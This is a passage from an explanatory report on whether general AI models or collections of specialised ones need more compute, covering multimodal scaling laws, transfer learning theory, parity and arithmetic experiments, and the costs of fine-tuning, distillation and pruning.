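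The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model. Training it on 1 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.5 to 7 times the compute at the crossover. Fine-tuning therefore saves compute overall only if the multilingual model already exists or is fine-tuned for many languages.

### Text, images and speech

Different media have less in common than different languages do. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted one scaling law to each medium and another to models trained on pairs of media. In their formula, the benefit of combining two media is constant, while the competition between them depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. This implies a "competition barrier", a combination of model size and data at which the benefit begins to outweigh the competition.

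Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, extended this approach to three media. They trained mixtures of experts with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and speech, in 268 experiments. Their formula replaces the number of parameters N with the smaller number effectively available to one medium:

N × e^(c(1 − h)).

Here h is the medium's share of the training tokens, and c measures how strongly the other media reduce its capacity. They found c = −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for speech. With a tenth of the training tokens, text keeps the equivalent of 66% of the parameters, images 47% and speech 19%.

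A similar factor, e^(vh), adjusts the amount of useful data, where h is now the other medium's share and v is positive if that medium helps.

| Medium added | Effect on text (v) | Effect on images (v) | Effect on speech (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Speech | about 0 | about 0 | – |

For example, adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens has about the same effect on text as removing 50 billion text tokens. Speech had small positive effects on text and images, but these varied so much between fits that Khandelwal and colleagues treat them as zero.

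The figure for images combines understanding pictures and generating them, and the results for the two differ greatly. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted them separately, text helped the model describe pictures (v = +0.40) but hurt its ability to generate them (−0.72). Speech data also helped it describe pictures. Competition between media may therefore be much weaker in a model that understands pictures but doesn't generate them.

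These coefficients allow a rough estimate of b. Suppose three specialists, one for each medium, have the same number of parameters and train on the same number of tokens, and a generalist trains on equal amounts of all three media. The table shows what the generalist needs to match one specialist at a time, assuming that the parameters in use grow in proportion to the total.

| Specialist to match | Parameters | Data per medium | Compute, relative to all three specialists | b |
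|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | × 1.4 | × 1.2 | × 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Images | × 1.8 | × 1.2 | × 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Speech | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 4.7 | 2.4 |

A generalist large enough to match the speech specialist would also match or beat the other two specialists, and a developer could probably save some compute by adjusting the mixture. Even so, all three values are well above the 0.97 for languages, and the value for speech is higher than the 2 predicted for unrelated tasks. A developer could avoid this excess by putting separate networks in one package, so it probably comes more from this way of training than from anything unavoidable about speech.

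Khandelwal and colleagues found that the different media did not use separate experts, which may explain why a mixture of experts didn't prevent the interference. They caution that the coefficients depend on how they turned images and sound into tokens. When they tested the formula on three larger or differently composed runs, eight of its nine loss predictions were within 2.6%, but none of those runs had equal shares of the three media.

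According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Shukor and colleagues trained 457 image-and-text models in 2025 and found little difference between architectures at large scale. At smaller sizes, models that combined the two media from the start did better.

### Why languages are an easy case

Different languages largely express the same ideas. Language models represent a word as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is its number of dimensions. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) show how much the overlap between languages can reduce the number of dimensions needed. They build each list from two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. "Dog" and "Hund" have the same first part and different second parts.

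The concept part needs the same number of dimensions however many languages there are. The language part needs only enough dimensions to distinguish the languages, and the number of distinguishable labels grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The language part therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of languages, and 30 extra dimensions are enough for all of the world's 7,000 or so languages.

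The theorem covers only the space needed to arrange the concepts. A model must also learn which words in each language go with which concepts, and that takes parameters and text for every language. The theorem is therefore consistent with the linear growth in compute that Longpre and colleagues measured.

The proof assumes that every language has the same concepts with the same relations between them. Chess and contract law don't share concepts in this way, so a model couldn't learn one by relabelling the other. The exponent for languages is therefore probably too low for unrelated tasks. If ten tasks shared half as much as ten languages do (46% of their parameters and 26% of their text), a dense generalist would need about 45c of training compute, compared with 10c for ten specialists.

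## Transfer: when more tasks make each one cheaper

One model can handle ten languages with only 1.7 times the parameters of a single-language model, because much of what it learns for one language also applies to the others. This is *transfer*, in which learning one task makes another easier to learn. Transfer is the main reason to think that one general system could need less computation than many specialised ones.

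Transfer can save compute or data in three ways. If several tasks need the same component, one system can learn it once instead of once per task. Learning an easy task can help a network learn a hard one that it would struggle to learn directly. And a task with few training examples can benefit from related tasks that have many.

### Components learned once

A program that recognises the handwritten letter A and one that recognises B must both ignore the size and slant of the writing. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how much less data such tasks need when they share a component. In his model, the shared layers of a network have W parameters and turn each input into k numbers, called features. Each task has its own small output, which weights the k features to give an answer.

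A network has learned reliably if its error on new examples is close to its error on the training examples. Baxter proved that the gap stays below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples of each of the n tasks is of the order

(1/ε²) × [(k + 1 + W/n) log(1/ε) + (1/n) log(1/δ)].

For a fixed standard of accuracy, this behaves like

k + W/n.

Each task needs about k examples to set its own k weights. The shared layers need about W examples, but these can come from any of the tasks, so each of the n tasks supplies only W/n of them.

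Suppose that the shared layers have 100,000 parameters, that there are 100 features, and that the formula gives the exact number of examples.

| Tasks (n) | Examples per task | Total, learned together | Total, learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,100 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 101,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 | 10,010,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 100,100,000 |
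| 10,000 | 110 | 1,100,000 | 1,001,000,000 |

The total for tasks learned together is W + nk. If each example passes only through the shared layers and the output for its own task, training compute rises in proportion to the total. A hundred tasks then need 1.1 times as much compute as one, and a thousand need twice as much. The earlier calculation gave the same figures for specialists that share 99.9% of their learning.

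In this model, the exponent b climbs from near 0 towards 1 as tasks are added, because the separate outputs account for a growing share of the examples. Going from 10 tasks to 100 raises the total number of examples by only 9%, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by 5.5. The generalist still keeps its advantage, because each extra task adds 100 examples to its total, while a new specialist would need 100,100.

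All of this depends on one small set of features working well for every task. Without any shared layers, W is 0 and each task needs about k examples, no matter how many other tasks there are. If the features don't suit some of the tasks, the network will make many errors on the training examples, and the formula guarantees only that it will make about as many on new ones.

An upper limit also can't prove that learning together saves data, because tasks might need fewer examples than their limit. Baxter addressed this for networks whose units can only output yes or no, by proving a lower limit of the same form, k + W/n, which matches the upper one apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. He did not consider running time, or whether training would find the right features.

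### Tasks with little data

Once a network has learned good features, a new task from the same family needs only about k examples, which in the case above means 100 instead of 100,100. This could make some systems possible that otherwise wouldn't be. A hospital with 500 scans of a rare disease can't train a large specialist from scratch on them, whatever its computing budget, but it might be able to add the disease to a network that has learned from millions of other scans. The formula cK^b doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each specialist can be trained with some finite amount of computation c.

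In a 1998 experiment, Baxter and Bartlett trained a network to recognise 400 Japanese characters. The features it learned were good enough to classify about 2,600 characters it had never seen. Baxter's theory guarantees that features will suit new tasks only if the number of training tasks grows in proportion to W, the number of parameters in the features. These features had several hundred thousand parameters, so the network did much better than the theory guarantees. Baxter suspects that his bound on the number of tasks needed is too pessimistic.

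Related data can also keep a large network from memorising a small dataset, as happened when frames from the game Assault improved predictions for Amidar. But processing the extra data takes compute. Suppose the target task has 1 million tokens of text and the related tasks have 1 billion. Training a network once through both takes about a thousand times as much compute as training one of the same size once through the target data alone. That may be worthwhile if nobody can get more target data, or if the developer also wants the related tasks done. Otherwise, the developer needs less target data but uses more compute.

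### Whether a generalist must be worse at each task

Baxter's formula assumes that the tasks already suit a common set of features. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks when a system that does many tasks can match specialists at all of them.

In Dalla Riva's model, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and a language model sorts these states into groups. It then predicts the next token from the group and the text so far. If two states in the same group lead to different next tokens, the language model can only predict a blend of the two, which increases its loss by what Dalla Riva calls the excess loss. The excess loss is zero exactly when the language model never groups states that its tasks require it to tell apart.

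Adding tasks can create new distinctions but can't remove old ones. A generalist with no excess loss on all its tasks combined therefore has none on any single task, so it does at least as well as any specialist on that specialist's own task.

For example, suppose one task depends on whether it is raining and another on whether it is the weekend. Each specialist needs two groups of states. The generalist needs four (wet weekend, dry weekend, wet weekday and dry weekday), which let it do both tasks perfectly.

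The theorem holds for a model with frozen parameters that makes ideal use of its groups and has enough capacity to keep all the necessary distinctions. It covers mixtures of experts, but not a model fine-tuned separately for each task. Dalla Riva says it describes the best possible model, not what real training produces. Interference caused losses in games because capacity ran short or training went wrong, and the theorem assumes that neither happens.

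It also leaves out how much complexity the extra distinctions add. Dalla Riva measures the complexity of a grouping in bits. If the four kinds of day are equally likely, each specialist needs 1 bit and the generalist needs 2, so combining the tasks saves no bits. If both tasks depended on the rain, the generalist would need only 1 bit. In general, it needs at least as many bits as the most demanding specialist and at most the total for all the specialists. These bits measure the information the model needs about the current situation, not its parameters or compute.

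A specialist can outperform a generalist when capacity is short. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (2026) compares a specialist that records only some of the independent numbers in an input with a generalist that records them all. The specialist benefits more from each bit at first, but its error can't fall below a floor set by the numbers it ignores.

Suppose, in a simplified version without noise, that the input has ten numbers and two of them account for 60% of what matters in later tasks. The table shows how much of the original error remains when each system spreads its bits evenly over the numbers it records.

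| Bits available | Specialist (two numbers) | Generalist (ten numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 76% |
| 6.5 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |

With few bits, the generalist does worse than the specialist because it spreads them too thinly. Above about 6.5 bits it does better, and the specialist can never get below 40%. This comparison is fair for someone who needs all the later tasks, but if only the two numbers matter, the specialist is the better choice at any budget.

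### Easy tasks as steps to hard ones

Some tasks build on others, but the theories so far treat all tasks alike. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a variant of the parity puzzles that Michaud had earlier used to test the quantization model. In this variant, the answers to easy puzzles are steps towards the answer to a hard one.

As before, the network must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Each of four easy puzzles uses a separate set of four positions out of 64, and the hard puzzle uses all 16 of those positions.

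Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on equal numbers of all five puzzles. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and different random starting parameters. Twenty-seven learned the hard puzzle within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the hard puzzle alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Mixed training was therefore a much faster way to learn the hard puzzle, even though four-fifths of the examples were easy puzzles.

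The likely explanation is that the hard puzzle gives a network almost no feedback on partial progress. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing, because the missing digit reverses the answer half the time. An easy puzzle has only 635,376 possible sets of positions. Once a network can solve all four easy puzzles, it only has to combine their answers. For instance, if the answers are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd.

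On this account, the first layer works out the four easy answers and the second combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer did worse. Only 19 of 40 learned the hard puzzle, and they took much longer, apparently not just because they had fewer parameters. But 19 is still far more than none, so Michaud and colleagues infer that training on easy puzzles also helps in some way that doesn't depend on combining their answers in a later layer.

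Both claims about how compute grows with the range of tasks fail in this experiment. A network that solved five puzzles took less compute to train than one meant to solve only the hardest, so even the weak claim, that more tasks need more compute, was false for these training methods.

This argument supports broad training, but not necessarily a broad system. A developer who wants to solve only the hard puzzle can train on all five and then try to prune whatever serves only the other four. The developer could also choose the easy puzzles deliberately, but would have to know that they are steps towards the hard one. Nobody has a complete list of the steps for tasks such as diagnosing a disease or proving a theorem, but training on a wide range of material may supply them without anyone having to identify them.

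Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong such effects are in real tasks. Parity is an extreme case because a partial solution is worthless. With most real skills, a partial solution is still useful. For example, a translator who knows 15 of the 16 words in a sentence can usually convey most of it. Michaud and colleagues also point out that developers can often train a good specialist on its own kind of data, and that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large body of text.

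### Which arithmetic tasks help one another

Easy tasks don't always help a model learn hard ones, so developers can't simply add as many as possible. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, Csaba Both, Benjamin Hoover and colleagues (2026) tested which combinations help. They trained very small language models on nested calculations such as "the maximum of 3 and the minimum of 7, 4 and 9", and looked for the smallest model that could learn each operation, defined as the size at which accuracy reaches 80% of its eventual level. Every test calculation contained a sequence of three numbers that was absent from the training data, so a model couldn't pass by memorising.

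The arithmetic was modular, so numbers wrap around as on a clock, and 15 + 9 gives 4 with a modulus of 20. Finding a maximum or minimum was easiest. Addition needed a model about ten times as large, as did alternating addition and subtraction.

| Task to learn | Trained together with | Smallest model that learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, modulus not prime | Multiplication | 3.6 times smaller |
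| Addition, prime modulus | Multiplication | No clear change |
| Addition | Alternating addition and subtraction | No smaller |
| Multiplication | Maximum | 3.3 times smaller |
| Multiplication, prime modulus | Maximum and addition | 1.3 times larger |

The first two figures come from the same pair of operations and differ only in the modulus. With a modulus of 20, an even number times any number is even, and two odd numbers add up to an even one, so a model that sorts numbers into odd and even can use this for both operations. With a modulus of 23, this pattern no longer holds. For example, 4 × 6 and 12 + 12 both equal 24, which wraps around to 1, an odd number. Since 23 is prime, it has no smaller divisor that could provide a similar pattern, so learning multiplication doesn't help a model learn addition in this way.

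The models' internal representations of numbers fit this explanation. In models trained on multiplication with a non-prime modulus, odd and even numbers formed separate clusters, and they still did when the models learned addition too. Models trained on addition alone showed little of this order. When a model learned maximum, median and addition together, it mastered them in that sequence, and its representation of the numbers became orderly before its addition improved. It needed half as many training steps as a model that learned only addition.

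Both and colleagues tested in two ways whether orderly descriptions cause success or only result from it. In one, they started a model on addition and multiplication and gradually moved it to addition alone. It got more than 95% of its answers right, whereas a model trained only on addition stayed at about 15%. Starting with maximum and median also worked, and allowed a model one-seventh the size to learn addition. Such a model needs a seventh of the compute for each token, though the earlier training on easy tasks adds to the total.

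The other test replaced the addition table with a random one, so that 3 + 4 might equal 19. Knowing the order of numbers doesn't help a model learn such a table. Training on maximum and median now made learning harder. The combined model needed about twice as many parameters and never learned the random table well (the paper gives its best accuracy as 60% in one place and about 20% in another). Easy tasks can evidently push a model towards a description of numbers that is wrong for a hard task.

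The benefit extends beyond numbers. Both and colleagues also trained models to combine rearrangements of six objects in which the first three never mix with the last three. According to the main text, practice at rearranging each half separately made the smallest workable model 5 to 6 times smaller. An appendix gives a much smaller reduction, from 1,900 parameters to 1,100 for 90% accuracy.

### Shared steps and surface likeness

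In these experiments, the benefit of learning two tasks together depended on whether one produced an intermediate result that the other could use, such as the parity of four digits or the order of the numbers. Learning addition together with finding a maximum helped a great deal, even though the two tasks look nothing alike. There was no benefit from combining addition with alternating addition, which looks almost identical to it.

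This would explain why text data helped a model describe pictures, which involves writing sentences, but did not help it generate pictures. Even a seemingly superficial similarity between two languages, such as a shared alphabet, gives a language model vocabulary entries that both languages use.

It would be more useful to know in advance which tasks will help one another. One suggestion, from Both and colleagues, is to look at how often each answer comes up. When two numbers are multiplied with a modulus of 20, the answer is 0 for 18% of the possible pairs and 1 for only 2%, so a model can learn the common answers first and then the rarer ones. When the numbers are added instead, every answer comes up equally often, so there is no easy place to start. This may explain which tasks are easy, but it is less good at explaining which ones help each other, because two easy tasks could have uneven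 answers and still share no steps. The researchers accept that they don't yet have a complete theory.

### From small networks to language models

Michaud and colleagues observe that the most capable systems for mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and cooking. Developers usually make a model for one field by adapting a general one. Hidden dependencies between skills could partly explain this. But developers might do the same even without any transfer between such distant subjects, because they can sell one general model for many purposes and reuse earlier training.

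A small experiment by Dalla Riva shows how a language model can learn a skill without being deliberately taught it. He trained tiny models to predict the next token in Lisp programs, varying how much of the code kept its brackets. He then measured how much higher each model's loss, or prediction error, was on code with shuffled brackets than on correct code. Models trained without any brackets showed no difference. The difference was 0.46 when a tenth of the code had its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did, so more than half of the benefit came from the first tenth of the relevant text. This skill is very close to the training task, so the result is weak evidence that learning to program would help a model reason about law.

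To measure transfer between distant skills, researchers would have to compare models of the same size that had seen the same amount of text on the target skill, with and without extra text on another skill. They would also have to count the compute spent on the extra text. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a model that got better at logic after learning to program had benefited from the programming or only from more training. The transfer scores for pairs of languages came from a comparison of this kind, and on average they were negative. The factors of 2 to 7 found in arithmetic come from very small models and tasks the researchers could pair deliberately, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much a large general model gains from its breadth.

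## Ways to make a specialist, and what each costs

Developers have four main ways to make a specialised model. Three of them usually start from a general model, so the compute they take depends heavily on whether the total includes training the general model.

| Method | What the developer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Trains a new model on text from one field | A great deal of suitable text |
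| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing general model further on text from the field | A general model and a little text |
| Distillation | Trains a small model to imitate a larger model's outputs | A larger model that can process all the training text |
| Pruning | Removes parts of a general model and retrains the rest | A general model and some text |

### Training from scratch

A model that starts from random parameters has to learn grammar and everyday vocabulary from the same text it learns the field from. A company's own documents are rarely enough for this. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on nine kinds of text, including legal documents, parliamentary debates and subtitles. The experiments used models with 126 million and 771 million parameters.

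The table shows each model's perplexity, which is the loss converted into the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. Lower perplexity is better. A million tokens is about ten books.

| Training | 1 million tokens from the field | 8 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, text from the field only | 227 | 45.6 | 17.6 |
| Small model, general text and then fine-tuning | 18.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
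| Larger model, general text and then fine-tuning | 14.4 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

Training from scratch on only ten books is useless, but the gap with fine-tuning narrows quickly as the amount of text grows. Longpre and colleagues found that training from scratch overtook fine-tuning after 144 to 283 billion tokens of a single language.

Developers can also make up for a shortage of target text with web text. Grangier and colleagues sorted a large English web collection into 1,024 groups of similar documents and checked which groups the target documents resembled. About 35% of the legal documents fell into a single group, for example, so that group supplied about 35% of the web text for the legal model. They trained the small model from scratch on this selection and then on the legal documents. With a million tokens of target text, this method, called importance sampling, beat even the fine-tuned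 larger model. The method took up to 130 hours on one graphics processor, and the developer has to repeat all of it for every new field.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on text from the field and stops when the error on held-out text stops falling. For the small model, fine-tuning on a million tokens took at most 0.02 GPU-hours, or 72 seconds, and 64 million tokens took half an hour. The earlier general training took up to 530 GPU-hours.

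A developer with many specialists also has to store them. Fifty fine-tuned copies of the larger model would have 38.6 billion parameters in total. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this storage by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small extra set for each field. Each set has about 5 million parameters, so the base and fifty sets have about 1 billion in total. Grangier and colleagues found that LoRA achieved a perplexity within 0.5 of ordinary fine-tuning. It needed 25% more training steps on a million tokens and three times as many on 64 million, but this was still trivial compared with the general training. Each specialist remains as large as the base, so it takes as much computation to run.

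### When a shared base pays off

If K is the number of specialists, their total training cost is

total cost = G + K × S,

where G is the cost of general training that all of them share and S is the extra cost of each specialist. Importance sampling has no shared stage, so G is 0 and S is 130 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning has a large G and a tiny S.

Grangier and colleagues also designed a base for making small specialists, called a projected network. It has 1.42 billion parameters, which a simple calculation turns into any of 32 small models with 126 million parameters each. During general training, each small model learns from a different group of web documents. The developer then picks the model whose documents best match the new field and fine-tunes it.

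They compared importance sampling with the projected network for 1, 7 and 50 tasks. The figures in the table come from applying the formula to the upper limits they give for each stage, with a million tokens of text per field. The table also includes the ordinary small model.

| Method | 1 task | 7 tasks | 50 tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 130 GPU-hours | 910 | 6,500 | Lowest |
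| Ordinary base, fine-tuned | 530 | 530 | 531 | 18.2 |
| Projected network, fine-tuned | 650 | 650 | 651 | 17.0 |

If T is the cost of making one specialist separately, the shared base takes less compute once

K > G / (T − S).

For the ordinary base, the break-even point is 530/129.98, or about 4.1 specialists, so sharing is more efficient from the fifth specialist onward. The projected network breaks even at five specialists and is more efficient from the sixth. With sharing, going from one task to fifty adds less than 0.2% to the total.

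These thresholds are based only on hours, but the importance-sampled models are also better. More general training probably wouldn't close the gap, since doubling the ordinary base's training from 200 to 400 GPU-hours reduced its perplexity after fine-tuning only from 18.6 to 18.2. A small model has little capacity, and general training uses some of it on text that the specialist will never see. Fine-tuning the larger model lowers the perplexity to 14.4, which is still worse than with importance sampling, and each specialist then takes about four times as long to run.

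The thresholds also depend on how long the developer trains the base. After only 100 GPU-hours, the projected network reached a perplexity of 18.6, compared with 17.0 after 600. A developer can also shorten the training in importance sampling, with some loss of quality, so the number of specialists at which sharing the base saves compute depends on the perplexity the developer will accept.

### Specialising larger models

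Heavier fine-tuning, on billions of tokens, is called continued pretraining. Malaquias Junior and colleagues trained legal, medical and accounting models this way. They gave general and specialised versions the same compute budget and compared how much each had used when it reached its lowest error. They expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, which have room for both general and specialised knowledge.

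In law, the only field for which they give the ratio, the opposite happened. The general figures below follow from their ratios.

| Model size | Tokens to lowest error, legal model | Tokens to lowest error, general model | General compute ÷ legal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.6 billion | about 54 billion | 1.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 12.6 billion | about 54 billion | 4.3 |

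The ratio rose because the larger legal model reached its best score much sooner than the smaller one, while the general model used nearly its whole budget at both sizes. Malaquias Junior and colleagues take this as a sign that larger specialists learn more from each token. Memorisation might also contribute, because the legal models trained on the same 8.4 billion tokens more than once. The smallest did best after four passes and the largest after one and a half.

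The ratio also gives a rough break-even point between training several specialists and training one general model. At 14 billion parameters, the general run used as much compute as 4.3 legal runs. If other fields behaved like law, five specialists would take more compute than one general model, although each would do better in its own field. At 1.5 billion parameters, two specialists would take more. The ratio leaves out the compute needed to find suitable text. To find legal text, GPT-4o rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for legal content, and a smaller model trained to give similar ratings then rated the whole collection.

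The medical and accounting models also beat the general ones on exams in their own fields, though they were trained on lower-rated pages. Pages on these subjects were so scarce that the researchers had to accept ratings as low as 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting, compared with more than 3 for law.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues also tested the models on Portuguese exams in other subjects, to check whether the filter had simply picked better-written pages, which would help in any subject. The general models did better on these exams, so the specialised models had gained something particular to their fields. On older English exams, which tested abilities the models had before the extra training, the larger specialists lost less ability than the general models, probably because they reached their best scores in fewer steps. All these trends are based on four model sizes and one collection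 of web pages.

### Distillation

Ordinary training text gives a model one right answer for each token. In distillation, a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the student model being trained learns to match these probabilities. After "the doctor prescribed a course of", the text might continue with "antibiotics", but the teacher would also assign some probability to "steroids" and almost none to "gravel". The student therefore gets more information from each token.

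Distillation requires compute for both the student and the teacher. A student with N_S parameters that learns from D_S tokens needs about 6 × N_S × D_S operations, as in ordinary training. Running the teacher, which has N_T parameters, on the same tokens takes 2 × N_T × D_S. Training the teacher beforehand on D_T tokens took 6 × N_T × D_T. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) add up these three terms, using a more exact count for small models, and leave out one or both teacher terms depending on the situation.

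Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens.

| Teacher costs that count | When this applies | Total FLOP | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Someone has already trained the teacher and stored its outputs | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 1 × |
| Running it | The teacher exists, but its outputs do not | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × |
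| Training it | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its outputs many times | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 13.8 × |
| Both | The developer trains a teacher for one student | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 16.5 × |

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text and fitted a scaling law to the results. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's compute or training text stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough text, ordinary training always matched distillation, even when the teacher's compute was not counted. When the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gave a lower loss.

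A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tried 24 teachers on a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of text. The student's results on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks improved most, by 4.3%, with a teacher of its own size trained on 300 billion tokens. A teacher with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training improved them by only 2.8%.

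Training that best teacher took six times as much compute as training the student. Training the student for longer would have taken much less. In Lu and Liu's ordinary training runs, a model of the same size scored about 4.5% higher when trained on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, which took 60% more compute. If the teacher already existed, running it would add only a third to the student's training compute, so distillation would take less compute than longer training. This comparison is approximate because the 4.3% and the 4.5% come from slightly different ways of averaging the benchmarks.

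The small specialist models of Grangier and colleagues fit the same pattern. A well-trained teacher improved them, but general training for the teacher and student together took up to 1,850 GPU-hours. The projected network achieved better results with fewer GPU-hours.

Distillation looks more efficient when several students share a teacher. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) used an existing 8-billion-parameter model to teach three smaller ones. They ran the teacher once over 1.7 trillion tokens, stored its 256 most likely next tokens at each position, and trained all three students on these outputs. Storing them took about 1.5 petabytes.

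For comparison, the last row of the table lists three models that other developers trained without this teacher. Their average benchmark scores were within 1.4 points of the corresponding students' scores.

| Stage | Compute (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original training of the teacher | 37 |
| Running the teacher once | 1.4 |
| Training the three students | 3.0 |
| Training three comparable models separately | 22 |

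These counts are about half of what the 6ND rule gives, presumably because Panferov and colleagues count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, but this doesn't affect the ratios. With the teacher already available, the three students took a fifth as much compute as the three comparable models. If the teacher's training counted in full, they would have taken nearly twice as much as those models. If each additional student saved the same amount, the total saving would exceed the compute used to train the teacher once there were seven students.

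The three students are small general models. Training specialists in different fields would save less computation, because each would learn from different text and the teacher would have to process all of it.

### Pruning

Pruning makes a specialist by removing parts of a general model. Michaud and colleagues scored each part by how much the loss on the narrow task would change without it, removed the parts with the lowest scores and retrained the rest on text from that task. Testing the parts of a language model one at a time would take too long, so they estimated all the scores at once from the gradient.

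They used this method to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, into a specialist in the programming language Python. The loss rose quickly as they removed neurons, but a little retraining brought it down again. One version had half the neurons of the original model and four-fifths of the dimensions the network uses to pass information between layers. After about 5,400 training steps, it predicted Python code as well as the original.

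At the same final size and with the same amount of Python text, the pruned models did much better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a teacher with 8 billion parameters. But the pruned models started with what Llama had already learned, whereas the others started from random parameters. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train Llama, so it applies to developers who already have a suitable general model. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size.

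A smaller experiment gave a similar result. It started with a network that recognises all ten handwritten digits, and the aim was to make smaller networks that only had to recognise the even digits, with 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch, and it was the only method that consistently reached that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

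Removing the lowest-scoring parts of the Llama models at first gave better results than removing parts at random, but after moderate retraining, both kinds of model did about equally well. This suggests that knowledge of Python is spread through the network rather than held in its own set of neurons that a developer could cut out and keep.

The evidence is stronger for neurons than for the internal dimensions. When Michaud and colleagues compared their estimated scores with the effects of removing parts, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions. Choosing dimensions by a score so weakly correlated with their importance is close to choosing at random, so it's unsurprising that the results were similar.

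Networks trained on two unrelated, hard parity puzzles also mixed their skills together. The researchers pruned the networks as far as they could while keeping only one skill, but some retraining often brought back part of the other. How much came back varied between networks. A training penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero separated the two skills and allowed heavier pruning. The same penalty made Llama easier to prune, but pruning first and retraining afterwards seemed more efficient overall.

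### Who bears the cost of the base model

Most specialists are built from a general model, and some of those general models were built from others. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, was made by pruning and distilling larger models. The compute used for these earlier models should count if the developer's decision can change how much is used. The table applies this rule to the small models of Grangier and colleagues.

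| Situation | What counts | Fine-tuned specialist | Importance-sampled specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist, no base yet | All of the base's training | 530 GPU-hours | 130 GPU-hours |
| Fifty specialists, no base yet | One-fiftieth of the base's training for each | 10.6 each | 130 each |
| Any number, base already exists | None of the base's training | 0.02 each | 130 each |

If a developer trains a base model to make only one specialist, all the compute used to train the base counts towards that specialist. This is why Busbridge and colleagues advise against training a teacher for a single student. If the developer makes many specialists from the same base, that compute is divided among them, and each one's share shrinks as their number grows. Only the extra training counts if the base already exists, because the compute used to train it can't be recovered, or if a company would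 have trained the base anyway, perhaps to run a chatbot.

Developers can make specialists from an existing base without repeating the general training, but only while that base remains good enough. A newer base needs its own general training, and developers have to make the specialists again. Over several years, the compute needed per specialist therefore depends on how many specialists they make from each base. A laboratory that makes three hundred spreads the general training across a hundred times as many specialists as one that makes three.

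When we ask whether the world could use less compute by replacing general models with specialists, we have to count the compute used to train the base model, even if that model already exists. Without it, the fine-tuned specialists would have been much worse or needed much more compute to train. If training the general model takes G and fine-tuning each of K specialists takes S, the set takes G + KS, which can never be less than G. The set can only take less training compute than a different general model trained with enough extra compute to match the specialists without fine-tuning.

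That extra compute can be large. In Grangier and colleagues' experiments, the larger model had an average perplexity of 28.1 on the nine kinds of text before fine-tuning, while the small one reached 18.2 after about a minute of fine-tuning on each. Some of this difference may come from the small model learning the format of the documents, which a general model could pick up from a few examples in its input.

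In a larger example, from programming, Malaquias Junior and colleagues report that Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of extra training on code, matched the general 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2. By the 6ND rule, the extra training took 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. If the small base model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, like the large model, including its training raises the total fivefold to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the large model's 8.4 × 10²³. If other fields needed as much extra training as programming, a developer could train the small base and make 36 specialists from it with the same compute as the large model.

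## The cost of running general and specialised systems

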